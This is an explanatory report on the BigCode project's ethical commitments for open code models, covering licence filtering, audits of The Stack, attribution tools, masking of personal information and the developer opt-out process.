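# The BigCode Project's Ethical Commitments for Open Code Language Models

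## Where BigCode's ethical commitments come from and where they are written

BigCode is an open research collaboration that builds code language models, which are trained largely on source code and can complete or write programs. It is led by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ServiceNow, which sells software for running businesses. The two companies announced the project on 26 September 2022. Its best-known products are The Stack, a large dataset of public source code, and StarCoder, a family of models trained on that dataset. The project also made ethical commitments about the consent of the programmers who wrote the code, the personal information the code contains, access to the project and its results, and how other people may use the models.

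*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing BigCode has to the ethical charter of BigScience, an earlier project on which BigCode modelled itself. Written by nine people from ServiceNow, Hugging Face and the Alan Turing Institute, it sets out the project's goals, how it makes decisions, how it handles data and its release terms. The index on BigCode's website lists eleven documents, including a mission statement, a code of conduct, a page on intellectual property and two model licences, but no ethical charter.

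### The BigScience Ethical Charter

BigScience was a research workshop that ran from May 2021 to July 2022. More than 1,000 volunteer researchers took part and trained BLOOM, a multilingual language model (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, *Stronger Together*, 2023). The workshop's Ethical Charter had three purposes: to let contributors commit to shared values, individually and as a group; to serve as a "pivot" for drafting later documents on specific ethical and legal questions; and to help spread the charter's values among other researchers.

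The drafting took months. Participants began with a shared document in which anyone could propose values, then held biweekly discussions across disciplines, according to Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*. Experts in applied ethics and law made the final revision. Members who disagreed with a value kept the right to object.

The charter separates intrinsic values, which are worth pursuing for their own sake, from extrinsic ones, which serve as means to them. It has five intrinsic values:

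- inclusivity, which covers a sense of belonging as well as non-discrimination;
- diversity of cultures, scientific fields and organisations;
- reproducibility of results;
- openness, both of the research process and of its products;
- responsibility, individual and collective, for social and environmental effects.

Each extrinsic value is tied to an intrinsic one. For instance, building a system that is multilingual from its conception serves diversity, and sharing meetings and progress with the community serves reproducibility. The extrinsic values were meant to be replaceable, so that BigScience could change its methods later without reopening the debate about its ends. To show why the distinction matters, Pistilli and colleagues describe a company that openly states that its system collects all of its users' personal data. The company is transparent, but transparency has moral worth only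 when it serves something else, such as accountability.

BigScience drew on Confucian ethics because Jernite and colleagues judged virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology ill-suited to a project with members from many countries and disciplines. Each of these Western traditions, they argued, works toward a unified definition of values, whereas Confucian harmony is a balance among parties who differ. In daily work, this meant deciding by consensus. Participants kept talking until they had dealt with all major objections, without requiring everyone to agree, and in a few cases they asked a core organiser to decide. A drawback of this pluralism is that the charter does not rank its values. Openness and responsibility may conflict when researchers release a powerful model. In such cases, the charter commits BigScience to open release that takes account of the risks, and otherwise refers readers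 to the licence and the model card (a standard description of a model's uses and limits).

According to the case study *BigScience* (2022), the charter shaped all the processes behind BLOOM and its training data. But it had no legal force of its own. Pistilli and colleagues class such charters as soft law, which is hard to enforce without an accompanying prescriptive document, such as a licence. For example, the charter names reproducibility as a value, the licence gives outsiders the right to study and reuse the model, and the model card lists the hardware they would need.

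Yacine Jernite and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who co-wrote that analysis, also wrote parts of BigCode's governance documentation. BigCode adopted the licences, the technical documentation and the code of conduct from the BigScience scheme, but not the charter at its centre. Hugging Face's multimodal research group wrote its own charter and published it as *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle*, so the omission was not a general policy at Hugging Face.

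### How BigCode began

The idea for BigCode came from a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Inspired by BigScience, de Vries proposed that the two companies jointly lead a similar collaboration on code. A research collaboration agreement between the companies then set the scope of the work, which was to collect and filter training data, train the models, and build a set of tests for them. Hughes and colleagues describe this agreement as the framework within which the companies invited other researchers to join.

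ServiceNow had collected much of the code before BigCode's public launch. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, ServiceNow's team downloaded 51.76 billion files between November 2021 and June 2022 from public repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. BigCode's later decisions about licences and consent were therefore mostly about which of this code to keep and publish.

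The founders objected mainly to secrecy. OpenAI had described its code model Codex in a 2021 paper but offered it only as an online service. BigCode's first technical goal was to match Codex with an open model of 12 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues point out that outsiders could not even be sure that the model behind the service was the one in the paper. BigCode's two leads, von Werra and de Vries, later listed the problems with closed models in a set of slides, *Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code* (2024). Without the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, researchers cannot run the model on their own machines or inspect its internal representations, and they have fewer ways to adapt it. Without the training data, they cannot look for biases in it or check whether it contained the test questions. Programmers cannot find out whether a company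 used their work or get it removed.

These two complaints concern different groups and need different remedies. Publishing the weights addresses only the researcher's complaint. Publishing the training data helps both groups, since programmers can then search it for their code, but it also redistributes that code to anyone who wants a copy. Much of BigCode's later work on consent and privacy dealt with this redistribution.

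In its launch announcement, *BigCode*, ServiceNow made a first concrete promise that the dataset would include only files from repositories with permissive licences.

- A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any reuse, usually on condition that the copyright notice stays in place.
- A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, allows reuse but requires people who distribute derived works to share them on the same terms. Weak copyleft licences, such as the LGPL, limit that duty to certain parts of the derived work.
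- Unlicensed code is public code in which no licence can be found. Its author has granted no general right of reuse.

Pistilli and colleagues explain that when code has no licence, US copyright law leaves its author the right to authorise copying and distribution, even if anyone can read the code. Anyone who builds a dataset from such code must rely on an exception such as fair use. Courts assess fair use by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the author's market.

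### Which document holds which promise

BigCode's broadest promises are also the weakest in law, because they are statements of intention that nobody signs. In *The Mission*, the project promises to work in the open and says it is "working on tools" to give programmers a say in whether their code enters the training data, and to credit them when a model reproduces their code almost verbatim.

Two further pages set rules for people inside the project. Everyone who joins must follow the code of conduct, which covers how participants treat one another but not how BigCode treats other people's data. The AI Alliance, an association of companies and research bodies, later adapted the code of conduct for its own members, and the penalties in its version rise to a permanent ban. The other page, BigCode's *How we manage IP*, covers intellectual property. Contributors must license their code under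 Apache 2.0, and BigCode will release its own code on the same terms, its documentation under a Creative Commons licence and its models under an "Open & Responsible AI License". For datasets, BigCode says only that it "intend[s]" to release them whenever it has the rights to do so.

The Governance Card is mainly a record of decisions already made. It is the same kind of document as model cards and the "system cards" that companies publish for their products, as its promoters explained in *BigCode* on the OECD's AI policy site. It also includes some commitments about the future. Hughes and colleagues planned to update The Stack every three months to remove code that its owners had withdrawn, but reserved the right to change the schedule. If BigCode could no longer maintain the dataset, it planned to stop distributing it in its existing form and to narrow the permitted uses. The Card gives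 outsiders no way to hold BigCode to either commitment.

The first binding duties are in the terms of use of The Stack, which users must accept before they can download it. Hugging Face requires them to follow the original licence of every file, including any duty to credit the author. They must also replace their copy when a newer usable version appears, and impose the same terms on anyone they share the data with. The licence database ScanCode LicenseDB lists the terms as *HuggingFace The Stack TOS 2023-07* and classes them as limited copyleft, presumably because of that last condition. Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2* add two conditions. Bulk downloads need an agreement with Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and with the French research institute Inria. Anyone who trains a model on the data must also follow Software Heritage's principles for training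 language models.

The model licences bind users in a similar way. BigCode released an early model, SantaCoder, under a first version of its OpenRAIL-M licence, and StarCoder under a revised one. Both licences allow free use and sharing but forbid a list of harmful uses, and anyone who passes on StarCoder must pass on similar restrictions. How far courts would enforce such terms is less certain. Pistilli and colleagues note that the consequences of breaching an open licence vary by country and that the case law is still developing. German and American courts have treated a breach as copyright infringement, while in France the claimant must choose between a copyright claim and a contract claim.

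BigCode's commitments thus legally bind the people who download from it much more than they bind BigCode itself. The programmers whose code is in The Stack are not parties to the terms of use or the model licences. If BigCode broke a promise to them, they would have to rely on rights they already had, under the licences on their own code or under copyright and data-protection law.

Because BigCode has no charter, there is also nothing to settle disagreements between its documents. BigCode promises on its mission page to release its models under permissive licences, but on its intellectual-property page it promises a licence that restricts use, which is not permissive in the ordinary sense of the word. BigCode followed the intellectual-property page.

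### Three dimensions of social impact

Hughes and colleagues name three areas in which participants tried to account for the project's effects on outsiders.

BigCode's first ethical commitment concerns the consent of data subjects. Code models depend on the paid and voluntary work of software developers, most of whom could not have had model training in mind when they chose a licence. BigCode responded by filtering code by licence and offering an opt-out, under which it used code unless the owner asked for its removal.

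The second area is privacy. People could prompt earlier code models to reproduce private information from their training data, and public code contains names, email addresses, passwords and access keys. BigCode used an automatic detector to mask such details before training StarCoder.

The third is software safety and security. A code model can help someone write malware, and it can suggest insecure code to a programmer who means no harm.

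These concerns differ in kind from the five BigScience values. BigCode's three areas all concern people who may never have heard of the project, while inclusivity, diversity and reproducibility describe how the BigScience researchers wished to work. BigScience did not list consent or privacy among its values, although it did commission legal research on privacy. BigCode kept some of the older values, including openness, which it stresses throughout its mission page, and environmental responsibility. It reported carbon emissions of 124 kilograms of CO2 equivalent for training SantaCoder and 16.68 tonnes for StarCoderBase, the larger model from which it made StarCoder.

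Consent and private information each have their own part of the Governance Card, with tools, numbers and known limitations, but safety and security does not. The licence forbids uses such as generating malware, and BigCode agreed to remove malicious files from the dataset when someone flagged them, but Hughes and colleagues describe no measure against insecure suggestions. They also report the project's own judgement that ethical aims sometimes forced trade-offs with performance, but that new technical and organisational tools more often resolved the tension.

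### Releases from 2022 to 2026

The table's dates up to May 2023 come from BigCode's *Milestones*. The Governance Card dates two events of early 2023, including the release of The Stack v1.2, to 2022, before the project existed.

| Date | Release | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | The Stack v1.0 | 30 programming languages; 18 licences, three of them weak copyleft |
| 1 December 2022 | The Stack v1.1 | 358 languages; 193 permissive licences; copyleft removed; first opt-outs applied |
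| 22 December 2022 | SantaCoder | 1.1 billion parameters; Java, JavaScript and Python |
| 20 March 2023 | The Stack v1.2 | Further opt-outs applied; GitHub issues and code-change histories released alongside |
| 4 May 2023 | StarCoderBase and StarCoder | 15.5 billion parameters; more than 80 languages |
| February 2024 | The Stack v2 and StarCoder2 | More than 600 languages; built with Software Heritage |
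| July 2026 | The Stack v3 | Full corpus of 113.7 terabytes in 770 languages; released by Hugging Face |

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) presents the 2024 releases as BigCode's own work, in partnership with Software Heritage. For the first dataset, a newer edition of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* lists a v1.3, which excludes repositories whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026 and those of users and organisations no longer on GitHub.

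*Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that The Stack v3 comes from Hugging Face's code research team, and Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* is hosted under the company's own code organisation, outside BigCode's collection. Three of the five authors worked on v2, and one of them, Leandro von Werra, co-led BigCode. Hugging Face also thanks the BigCode community for its work on filters, the detection of personal information and dataset governance, and still lets developers opt out. The third version is therefore good evidence of what happened to BigCode's commitments once a single company continued the dataset, but BigCode as a collaboration did not make the choices in it.

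## Choosing the training data: licences, attribution and personal information

BigCode did not ask programmers for permission before using their code. Hughes and colleagues base their case for consent on the licences programmers had already chosen and on the right to have code removed later. People who publish under an open-source licence often want others to reuse their work, so BigCode took such a licence as a sign of willingness.

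Some people argue that a model is a derivative work of its training data, so the model and all its output must comply with that data's licences. Others hold that training falls under an exception such as fair use. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe both positions in *The Stack*. They left out copyleft code because copyleft advocates had objected most strongly to its use in training.

### The licence filter in The Stack v1

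ServiceNow's team downloaded 137 million repositories. GitHub's public records listed a licence for 26.4 million of them. For the rest, the team ran a program that looks for licence texts and attaches a confidence score to each guess. The team found no licence for about 82% of all the repositories. MIT was the most common licence, at 9.6% of repositories, followed by Apache 2.0 at 2.7%.

BigCode counted a repository as permissive only if the best guess for every licence file in it was a permissive licence. It then kept any file that appeared in at least one permissive repository. This rule kept permissive files that had been copied into copyleft projects, but Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledged that it also let in copyleft files that someone had wrongly copied into a permissive project. For the 30 languages in the first release, the filter cut the data from 29.6 to 3.1 terabytes.

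The 18 licences accepted for v1.0 included three weak copyleft licences, the Mozilla (MPL), Eclipse (EPL) and GNU Lesser (LGPL). BigCode had mistakenly classed them as permissive and learned of the error only after finishing its experiments. Files under these licences made up less than 0.5% of the Python data. For v1.1, BigCode removed them and replaced its own list with one from the Blue Oak Council, a group that rates permissive licences. The new list had 193 entries, and the data for the same 30 languages grew to 3.4 terabytes despite the removals.

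### What the filter cost in performance

Kocetkov and colleagues measured how the choice of training data affected performance by training small models, with 350 million parameters each, on different selections of Python code. They tested the models on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. The pass@1 score estimates how often a single attempt at a problem passes its tests, and pass@100 estimates how often at least one of 100 attempts passes. The table also gives their scores for CodeGen, a model of the same size from another group.

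| Training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All licences | 13.1% | 36.7% | 17.4% | 53.6% |
| All licences, near-duplicates removed | 16.6% | 44.0% | 23.0% | 61.0% |
| Permissive only | 11.0% | 27.2% | 11.6% | 45.0% |
| Permissive only, near-duplicates removed | 13.9% | 37.0% | 15.9% | 54.7% |
| CodeGen | 12.8% | 35.2% | 14.1% | 51.8% |

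With near-duplicates removed, restricting the training data to permissively licensed code lowered pass@100 by 7 points on HumanEval and about 6 on MBPP. Removing near-duplicates had raised scores by more than that, so the permissive model still scored slightly higher than CodeGen. Some test problems were in the training data, but when the researchers removed them and trained again, the licence restriction still lowered the HumanEval score, from 45.5% to 36.0%.

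The experiment does not separate the effect of the licences from the effect of having less data, because the permissive collection held 191 gigabytes of Python before the removal of near-duplicates and the all-licence collection held 738. It also does not separate copyleft code from unlicensed code, though unlicensed repositories were so much more common that they probably account for most of the difference. At a larger scale, the restriction did not stop BigCode from reaching its original goal. According to Hughes and colleagues, the StarCoder models matched or beat OpenAI's Codex service.

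### Unlicensed code in versions 2 and 3

For The Stack v2, BigCode changed both its method of finding licences and its rule about which files to keep. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, had no licence information at the level of the repository for 96.93% of repositories. For these, they worked out a licence for each file:

1. They selected every file whose name suggested that it might contain or mention a licence, such as LICENSE, MIT.txt or README.
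2. They ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on the selected files.
3. They assigned each licence to all files in the same folder as the licence file and in the folders below it.
4. They labelled each file as permissive, non-permissive or unlicensed, and discarded the non-permissive ones.

Suppose a repository has an MIT licence in its top folder and a GPL licence in a subfolder called parser. Only the MIT licence covers main.py, in the top folder, so that file stays in the dataset. But parser/read.c is below both licence files. Hugging Face explains in its documentation for v3, which uses the same method, that it merges the licences in such cases and rejects the file if any of them is non-permissive, so read.c is left out. Under the v1 rule, the GPL licence would have disqualified the whole repository, including main.py.

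Now suppose the programmer who copied read.c into the project forgot to copy its licence file, and only a comment at the top of read.c mentions the GPL. ScanCode does not scan read.c, because the filename does not suggest a licence, so the file inherits the MIT licence from the top folder. If the top folder has no licence either, read.c counts as unlicensed.

Failing to find a file's licence matters more in v2 than in v1. Because v2 includes unlicensed files, it also includes code whose licence BigCode failed to find, which v1 would have left out.

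The change is also hard to reconcile with BigCode's original argument about consent. If an open licence shows that the author welcomes reuse, unlicensed code gives no such indication. Lozhkov and colleagues say they excluded code under commercial licences because its creators did not intend it for commercial use, and copyleft code because they were unsure how its community felt about training and because there was relatively little of it. They give no reason in the same passage for admitting unlicensed code.

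Uncertainty about the authors' wishes applies at least as much to unlicensed code, whose authors have not agreed even to the conditional reuse that copyleft licences allow. The amount of data is a more plausible explanation for the decision, since most repositories have no licence and the 2022 experiments had shown that a model trained on all the code did better. One can still defend the decision, for example by arguing that training is fair use and that many programmers never think about licences. But that is not the argument in the Governance Card, and it leaves the opt-out as the only form of consent for unlicensed code.

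Hugging Face kept the rule for v3. It labels every file in both released collections as either permissively licensed or without a licence, so users who object to unlicensed code can filter it out. Other dataset builders have already applied a stricter rule to v2. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025), for example, filtered the version used for StarCoder2 again to keep only selected licences.

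### Independent audits of the licence labels

Two university groups have checked how much restrictively licensed code got into the training data. In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024) examined The Stack v1 and five other datasets. They downloaded up to 10,000 repositories per programming language under strong copyleft licences (GPL versions 2 and 3, and the AGPL) and looked for exact copies of their files in the datasets. They also searched the opening comment of each file for the names of these licences and other claims of ownership.

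Katzy and colleagues examined 262.7 million files in The Stack and found that 16.1 million (6.1%) were exact copies of files in the copyleft repositories. They note that a duplicate alone does not prove a violation. An identical file may have started in a permissive project and moved legally into a copyleft one. The GitHub-Code dataset had a lower share of duplicates (4.8%), even though it openly includes copyleft code.

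The opening comments are better evidence because they name a licence in the file itself. Katzy and colleagues found strong copyleft licences in the comments of 2.07 million files in The Stack, or about 0.8%, compared with 6.6% in GitHub-Code and 15.2% in CodeParrot, which are both unfiltered. The filter evidently removed most, but not all, copyleft code.

They also found 5.07 million opening comments in The Stack with other language about ownership or copying. Some of their search phrases, such as "please do not share", suggest that the author objected to redistribution. But "following conditions are met" is part of the standard text of the permissive BSD licences, so the total overstates how many authors objected.

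Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, audited the 582.9 million distinct files in the larger of two training subsets of The Stack v2. They compared these files with World of Code, a research collection that covers the version histories of nearly all public repositories. For each file that appeared in more than one project, they identified the project with the earliest commit of that file and compared its licence with the one recorded in The Stack.

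About 90.3 million files (15.5%) had been reused in this way. For 67.4% of these, The Stack named a different project from the one where the file first appeared. In 22.5 million cases the licences differed too:

| Label in The Stack v2 | Licence of the original project | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None found | 10.26 million |
| None found | Permissive | 9.31 million |
| None found | Restrictive | 1.87 million |
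| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.02 million |

The last two rows are the most serious and together cover 2.89 million files, or about 0.5% of the subset. Nearly two-thirds of these files had no licence label in The Stack, so excluding unlicensed code would have kept them out. The smaller subset, which covers only 17 widely used programming languages, still had about 286,000 files from projects with restrictive licences. Some of these cases may be harmless, because Jahanshahi and Mockus assume that a project's licence applies to all its files, which is not always true.

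A share of half a per cent is small, and neither audit shows that BigCode was careless. Copying is so common in open-source software that a repository's licence file is often weak evidence of where the code came from. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents a later training dataset, describes v1's filter as a heuristic that could not guarantee the licence of any single file. The dataset still includes 26.6 billion tokens from v1, because the team knew of no larger public collection built with the explicit aim of keeping only permissive code.

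### Attribution

Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode also "chose to only keep licenses without an attribution clause" because it could not guarantee that people who used its models would credit the programmers who wrote the training code.

BigCode did not apply this condition as written. Doing so would have removed almost the entire dataset. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, by far the most common in the data, both require people who redistribute the code to keep its copyright notices. Kocetkov and colleagues counted 16.9 million repositories under these two licences, and fewer than 0.7 million under the Unlicense and CC0, the most common licences that don't require attribution.

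The v1.1 list includes several licences that demand more prominent credit than a notice in the source code, among them the four-clause BSD licence, which requires an acknowledgement in advertising, and the Attribution Assurance License. The statement by Hughes and colleagues therefore doesn't match the list even if they meant only licences of this kind. It also contradicts the dataset's terms of use, which require users to honour attribution clauses where relevant.

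BigCode accepted code under licences that require attribution and gave users a way to look up whom to credit. With SantaCoder, it released a tool that checks whether generated code appears in the training data. The tool has a quick membership test and a full-text search that returns likely matches and their sources. BigCode released a similar tool, StarCoder Dataset Search, with StarCoder.

The model does not check for copied code or add attribution itself. A programmer has to suspect that it has copied something, paste the code into the search tool, decide whether a match is close enough to matter, find the licence and add the notice. A programmer who uses the model through another company's product may never hear of the tool.

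Katzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which 81% of StarCoder's top 100 outputs were direct copies of code on GitHub. The top 100 outputs are not a random sample, so the figure does not measure how often the model copies in ordinary use.

Even a careful user may credit the wrong person. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that, for about one file in ten in the subset they studied, The Stack's records lead to a project that had copied the code from elsewhere. BigCode's method of removing near-duplicates may contribute to this, because its criteria don't favour the original author. Among similar files, Lozhkov and colleagues preferred the one from the repository with the most stars and forks (GitHub's measures of popularity and copying), and broke ties by latest commit date.

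Open training data makes it possible to attribute generated code. The method in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) traces generated code back to its source, which requires the training data and a record of each file's author and licence. The Stack v2 provides a permanent identifier, a repository name and the detected licences for each file. If a model's training data is secret, no one outside the company that developed it can run such a search.

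Few developers who build on permissively labelled material pass on its licence notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application, and found that only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models came with the licence texts and notices users need to comply. The audit covers the whole field, not The Stack specifically, but it suggests that a clause in the terms of use does little to get authors credited.

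### Finding and masking personal information

If a model learns a name or a password from public code, its developers have no reliable way to remove it afterwards, so BigCode decided to mask such details before training.

BigCode first tried to detect personal information when preparing SantaCoder's training data. *SantaCoder* (2023) describes a test of the detection system on 400 annotated files, which contained 214 email addresses, 99 IP addresses and only 34 secret keys. For StarCoder, BigCode wanted something better than search patterns or the commercial products it had tried, and that required many more examples.

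The team chose 12,000 samples of about 50 lines each, in 31 programming languages. It picked 5,100 of them at random so that the collection would not be limited to files in which existing tools had already found personal information. Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, then had 1,399 workers in 35 countries mark the personal information in the samples. Toloka reports that they worked 4,349 hours and finished in four days. Some of the workers were not programmers, so the company split the work into small steps, each dealing with one kind of information.

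*StarCoder* (2023) notes that names in licence headers may not need masking, because authors usually put them there on purpose to receive credit. The team checked 300 files by hand and dropped one category from the detector's training because of the results. The category was probably account IDs, since the workers had labelled them but they are missing from the list of things the finished detector looks for.

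BigCode set the workers' pay at $7.30 an hour, just above the US federal minimum wage. It also required that this amount buy as much in the worker's country as $16.50 would in the United States, a figure based on the highest state minimum wage. It therefore limited the work to countries where prices were low enough. Hughes and colleagues report that Hugging Face paid the workers $39,000 in total and that Toloka waived its fees. That total is about $9 for each hour of work Toloka counted. BigCode chose Toloka after finding that most other providers would not give it enough information or guarantees about pay.

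The resulting detector, StarPII, had an overall F1 score of 90%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that really are personal information with the share of all personal information that the detector flags. If the two were equal, StarPII would miss about one item in ten. Hughes and colleagues give only the overall score, not one for each type of information, although a missed password can let a stranger into someone's account and so usually does more harm than a missed name in a comment. They do say that StarPII improved on search patterns most clearly for secret keys.

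BigCode and Hugging Face used the detector on the data they prepared for training, but not on the larger collections they released:

| Collection | Personal information masked? |
|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | No |
| StarCoderData (prepared from v1 to train StarCoder) | Yes |
| The Stack v2 | No; BigCode released file identifiers and masked the contents when it trained StarCoder2 |
| The Stack v3, training set | Yes |
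| The Stack v3, full corpus | No |

Masking for StarCoder2 also varied by source. Lozhkov and colleagues ran the full detector on source code and on discussions from GitHub, masked only email addresses in scientific papers, and left Wikipedia as it was.

Hugging Face warns that the full v3 corpus may contain working credentials and other personal data, and makes users responsible for masking such data in whatever they take from it. All of this was already public on GitHub, but deleting a leaked password there does not remove the copies in the dataset. The company also acknowledges that the masked training set may still contain email addresses, IP addresses and keys that the detector missed.

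The annotated samples are sensitive because they show exactly where the secrets are. Hugging Face's *PII dataset* is therefore available only to people who agree to its terms, and BigCode decides on access case by case.

Masking the code does not make the programmers who wrote it anonymous. In Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow*, a page from a transparency index for AI developers, BigCode states that readers can infer usernames from StarCoderData. The dataset has a column of repository names, and on GitHub each of these begins with the name of the account that owns it. The v3 training set keeps the same information. Removing it would protect programmers' privacy, but users could no longer tell whom to credit.

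## Consent by opt-out: how developers could withdraw their code

Programmers can also use the account names that remain in the datasets to find their own code. On 15 November 2022, BigCode released a lookup tool called "Am I in The Stack". Anyone who finds their repositories there can ask BigCode to remove them.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer has ten public repositories on GitHub and wants to withdraw two of them. Since BigCode simplified the process in March 2023, the request goes as follows:

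1. The developer enters a GitHub username in the lookup tool and sees which of the account's repositories are in The Stack.
2. The developer follows a link to a partly completed request on GitHub, lists the two repositories and submits it. Someone who is already logged in and wants to withdraw everything needs only two clicks.
3. BigCode checks automatically that the username on the request matches the owner of the repositories.
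4. BigCode stores the request and leaves the two repositories out of the next version of the dataset and all later ones.

The request can also cover commits (recorded changes to code) and issues (discussion threads about a project), which BigCode collected separately.

Kocetkov and colleagues first took opt-out requests through a web form, where developers entered their GitHub username and the email address linked to their GitHub activity. They planned to later let people withdraw single files and to accept requests from contributors who did not own the repository. BigCode later let developers choose whether to withdraw repositories, commits or issues. But according to BigCode's *Datasets* page, which has the current instructions, only owners can have repositories removed. Hughes and colleagues explain that they chose to follow GitHub's rules, which give the owner control of a repository.

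GitHub displays opt-out requests publicly, so a developer who wants to withdraw code because it contains a password must either point to it in public or email BigCode. Hughes and colleagues give the email address for reporting personal information, malicious code and wrong licences.

### What a removal does not reach

The first problem is that opting out does not remove copies of a developer's code from other people's repositories. If Ana publishes a file under the MIT licence, Ben copies it into his own project, and Ana later opts out, BigCode removes Ana's repository but keeps the copy in Ben's because he has not opted out. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that it needs more work. An audit by Jahanshahi and Mockus showed that the limitation affects a lot of code.

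For v3, Hugging Face has the records it would need to find many such copies. In the full corpus, it lists every repository that contains a given file and groups nearly identical files. It downloaded forks only if they had at least five stars, and it recorded where each one came from. But it describes removal only in terms of whole repositories. Deleting every copy would sometimes be hard to justify, since the MIT licence allows Ben to publish the file and he may have improved it.

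Shared projects have a different problem, because they can have hundreds of authors but only one owner. In July 2026, a contributor to NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, reported that v3 included all of the organisation's repositories. The contributor objected but could not opt out on the organisation's behalf, and used the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"* to ask someone who could. Another participant, who welcomes the use of their own contributions for training, offered to put the question to the project's steering committee.

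Any decision such a committee makes overrules some of the contributors. Hugging Face could not easily separate each contributor's work, because for v3 it collected only one snapshot of each repository, without the history that shows who wrote which lines.

The username check also causes trouble for people who have deleted their GitHub accounts, because they can't send a request from them. BigCode warns in the lookup tool that The Stack v2 may include repositories that Software Heritage had archived but that are no longer on GitHub. Hugging Face dealt with this in v1.3 of the first dataset by removing the repositories of all users and organisations no longer on GitHub.

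Opting out does not change a model that BigCode has already trained. BigCode trained StarCoder on v1.2 and StarCoder2 on v2.0.1. A developer who opted out after the deadlines for those versions can keep their code out of later datasets, but both models were still trained on it, and the model licence does not require anyone to switch to a newer model.

### How many developers opted out

| Dataset | Deadline for requests | People or organisations | Removed |
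|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1.1 | 31 October or 15 November 2022 | 9 | 138 repositories |
| The Stack v1.2 (used for StarCoder) | 9 February 2023 | 44 | No figure given |
| The Stack v2 (used for StarCoder2) | 20 November 2023 | 91 | 1,561 repositories |
| The Stack v1.3 | 29 July 2026 | No figure given | No figure given |

*SantaCoder* gives the earlier date for v1.1, and BigCode's changelog gives the later one. BigCode released the lookup tool on 15 November, so developers had had almost no time to use it by either date. The nine people who had asked to withdraw their code by then owned 299 repositories, and the licence filter had already kept 161 of these out of v1.0.

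For StarCoder2, BigCode added the new repositories to the lookup tool and announced the upcoming training run on X. Lozhkov and colleagues then removed 22,066 source-code files because of opt-outs, or roughly one in 30,000. A malware scan removed more than twice as many. The team also applied opt-outs to GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project), but not to the documentation, Stack Overflow discussions or scientific papers in the training data.

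Requests seem to have become much more common after that. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, a participant counted more than 1,700 on GitHub. This is one user's count and may include repeated requests, but it is so far above 91 that most of the requests probably came after the StarCoder2 deadline. One likely reason is that v2 also included unlicensed code, so many more programmers could find their work in it.

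Even 1,700 is a tiny number beside the 224 million repositories in the full v3 corpus, but this doesn't show that the other owners agreed. Most may not mind, or most may not know about The Stack, since BigCode publicised the opt-out mainly through social media, webinars and community events.

### Planned updates and actual releases

Outsiders can check three of BigCode's promises against its releases: updates every three months, the requirement that users move to the newest version, and the plan to withdraw the dataset in its current form if maintenance ended. The withdrawal plan included limits on training new language models.

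The first updates came at about the promised pace. BigCode released v1.1 five weeks after v1.0, and v1.2 less than four months after that. A change log for BigCode's *the-stack-metadata* (2023), a companion dataset, records that BigCode removed opted-out repositories on 13 March 2023, a week before it released v1.2.

Updates to v1 then stopped for more than three years. According to Hugging Face, v1.2 covers opt-out requests made by 9 February 2023, and the next version, v1.3, covers those made before 29 July 2026. A three-monthly schedule would have produced about 13 updates in between. The schedule was only a plan, so the gap did not break a firm commitment, but a developer who opted out in March 2023 had to wait until the summer of 2026 for a version of the first dataset without their code.

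The gap also weakened the duty to update. Hugging Face collects the email address of everyone who accepts the terms for The Stack v1, and says it will email them when the newest usable version changes. By 3 May 2023, people had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times. Requiring these users to update could have removed newly opted-out code from all their copies, but v1 had no newer version for them to switch to until v1.3.

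For v3, Hugging Face seems to have dropped the duty to replace old copies. Neither collection's documentation mentions it, and the dataset's license, the Open Data Commons Attribution License, allows commercial use as long as users credit the source. Hugging Face says it applied opt-outs before the release and will remove more repositories before each patch release, but it gives no schedule. At release in July 2026, it listed only one version, v3.0. Someone who downloaded that version then could keep using code that its owner later withdrew.

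Whether BigCode broke its promise to withdraw the dataset depends on what counts as maintenance. It kept processing requests for v2 while v1 went without updates, and it eventually updated v1 too. But v1 remained available for training throughout that gap, and people still use it. Hugging Face counted 23,755 downloads in one month around the time of v1.3. BigCode recommends the edition without near-duplicates for training, and in July 2026 that edition's changelog on Hugging Face still ended at v1.2. It may have received the same update since.

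### Complaints that requests went unserved

The participant who counted 1,700 requests also wrote that BigCode did not appear to have acted on the earliest ones, because the code was still in the dataset. BigCode removes repositories in batches when it prepares a new version, and it can do so without closing the requests on GitHub. The long list of open requests that critics sometimes cite is therefore weak evidence of inaction. A repository that appears in a version whose deadline fell after its owner's request would be better evidence.

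The most detailed complaint is in *Legal issue(s)*, on the page for The Stack v2, where a developer with the username arborelia reported looking up a repository of solutions to programming puzzles. According to the lookup tool, BigCode had removed the repository from v2.1, but it was still in v2.0.1, which Hugging Face was still distributing. By this account, BigCode did act on the request, and the developer was complaining that the old version stayed online.

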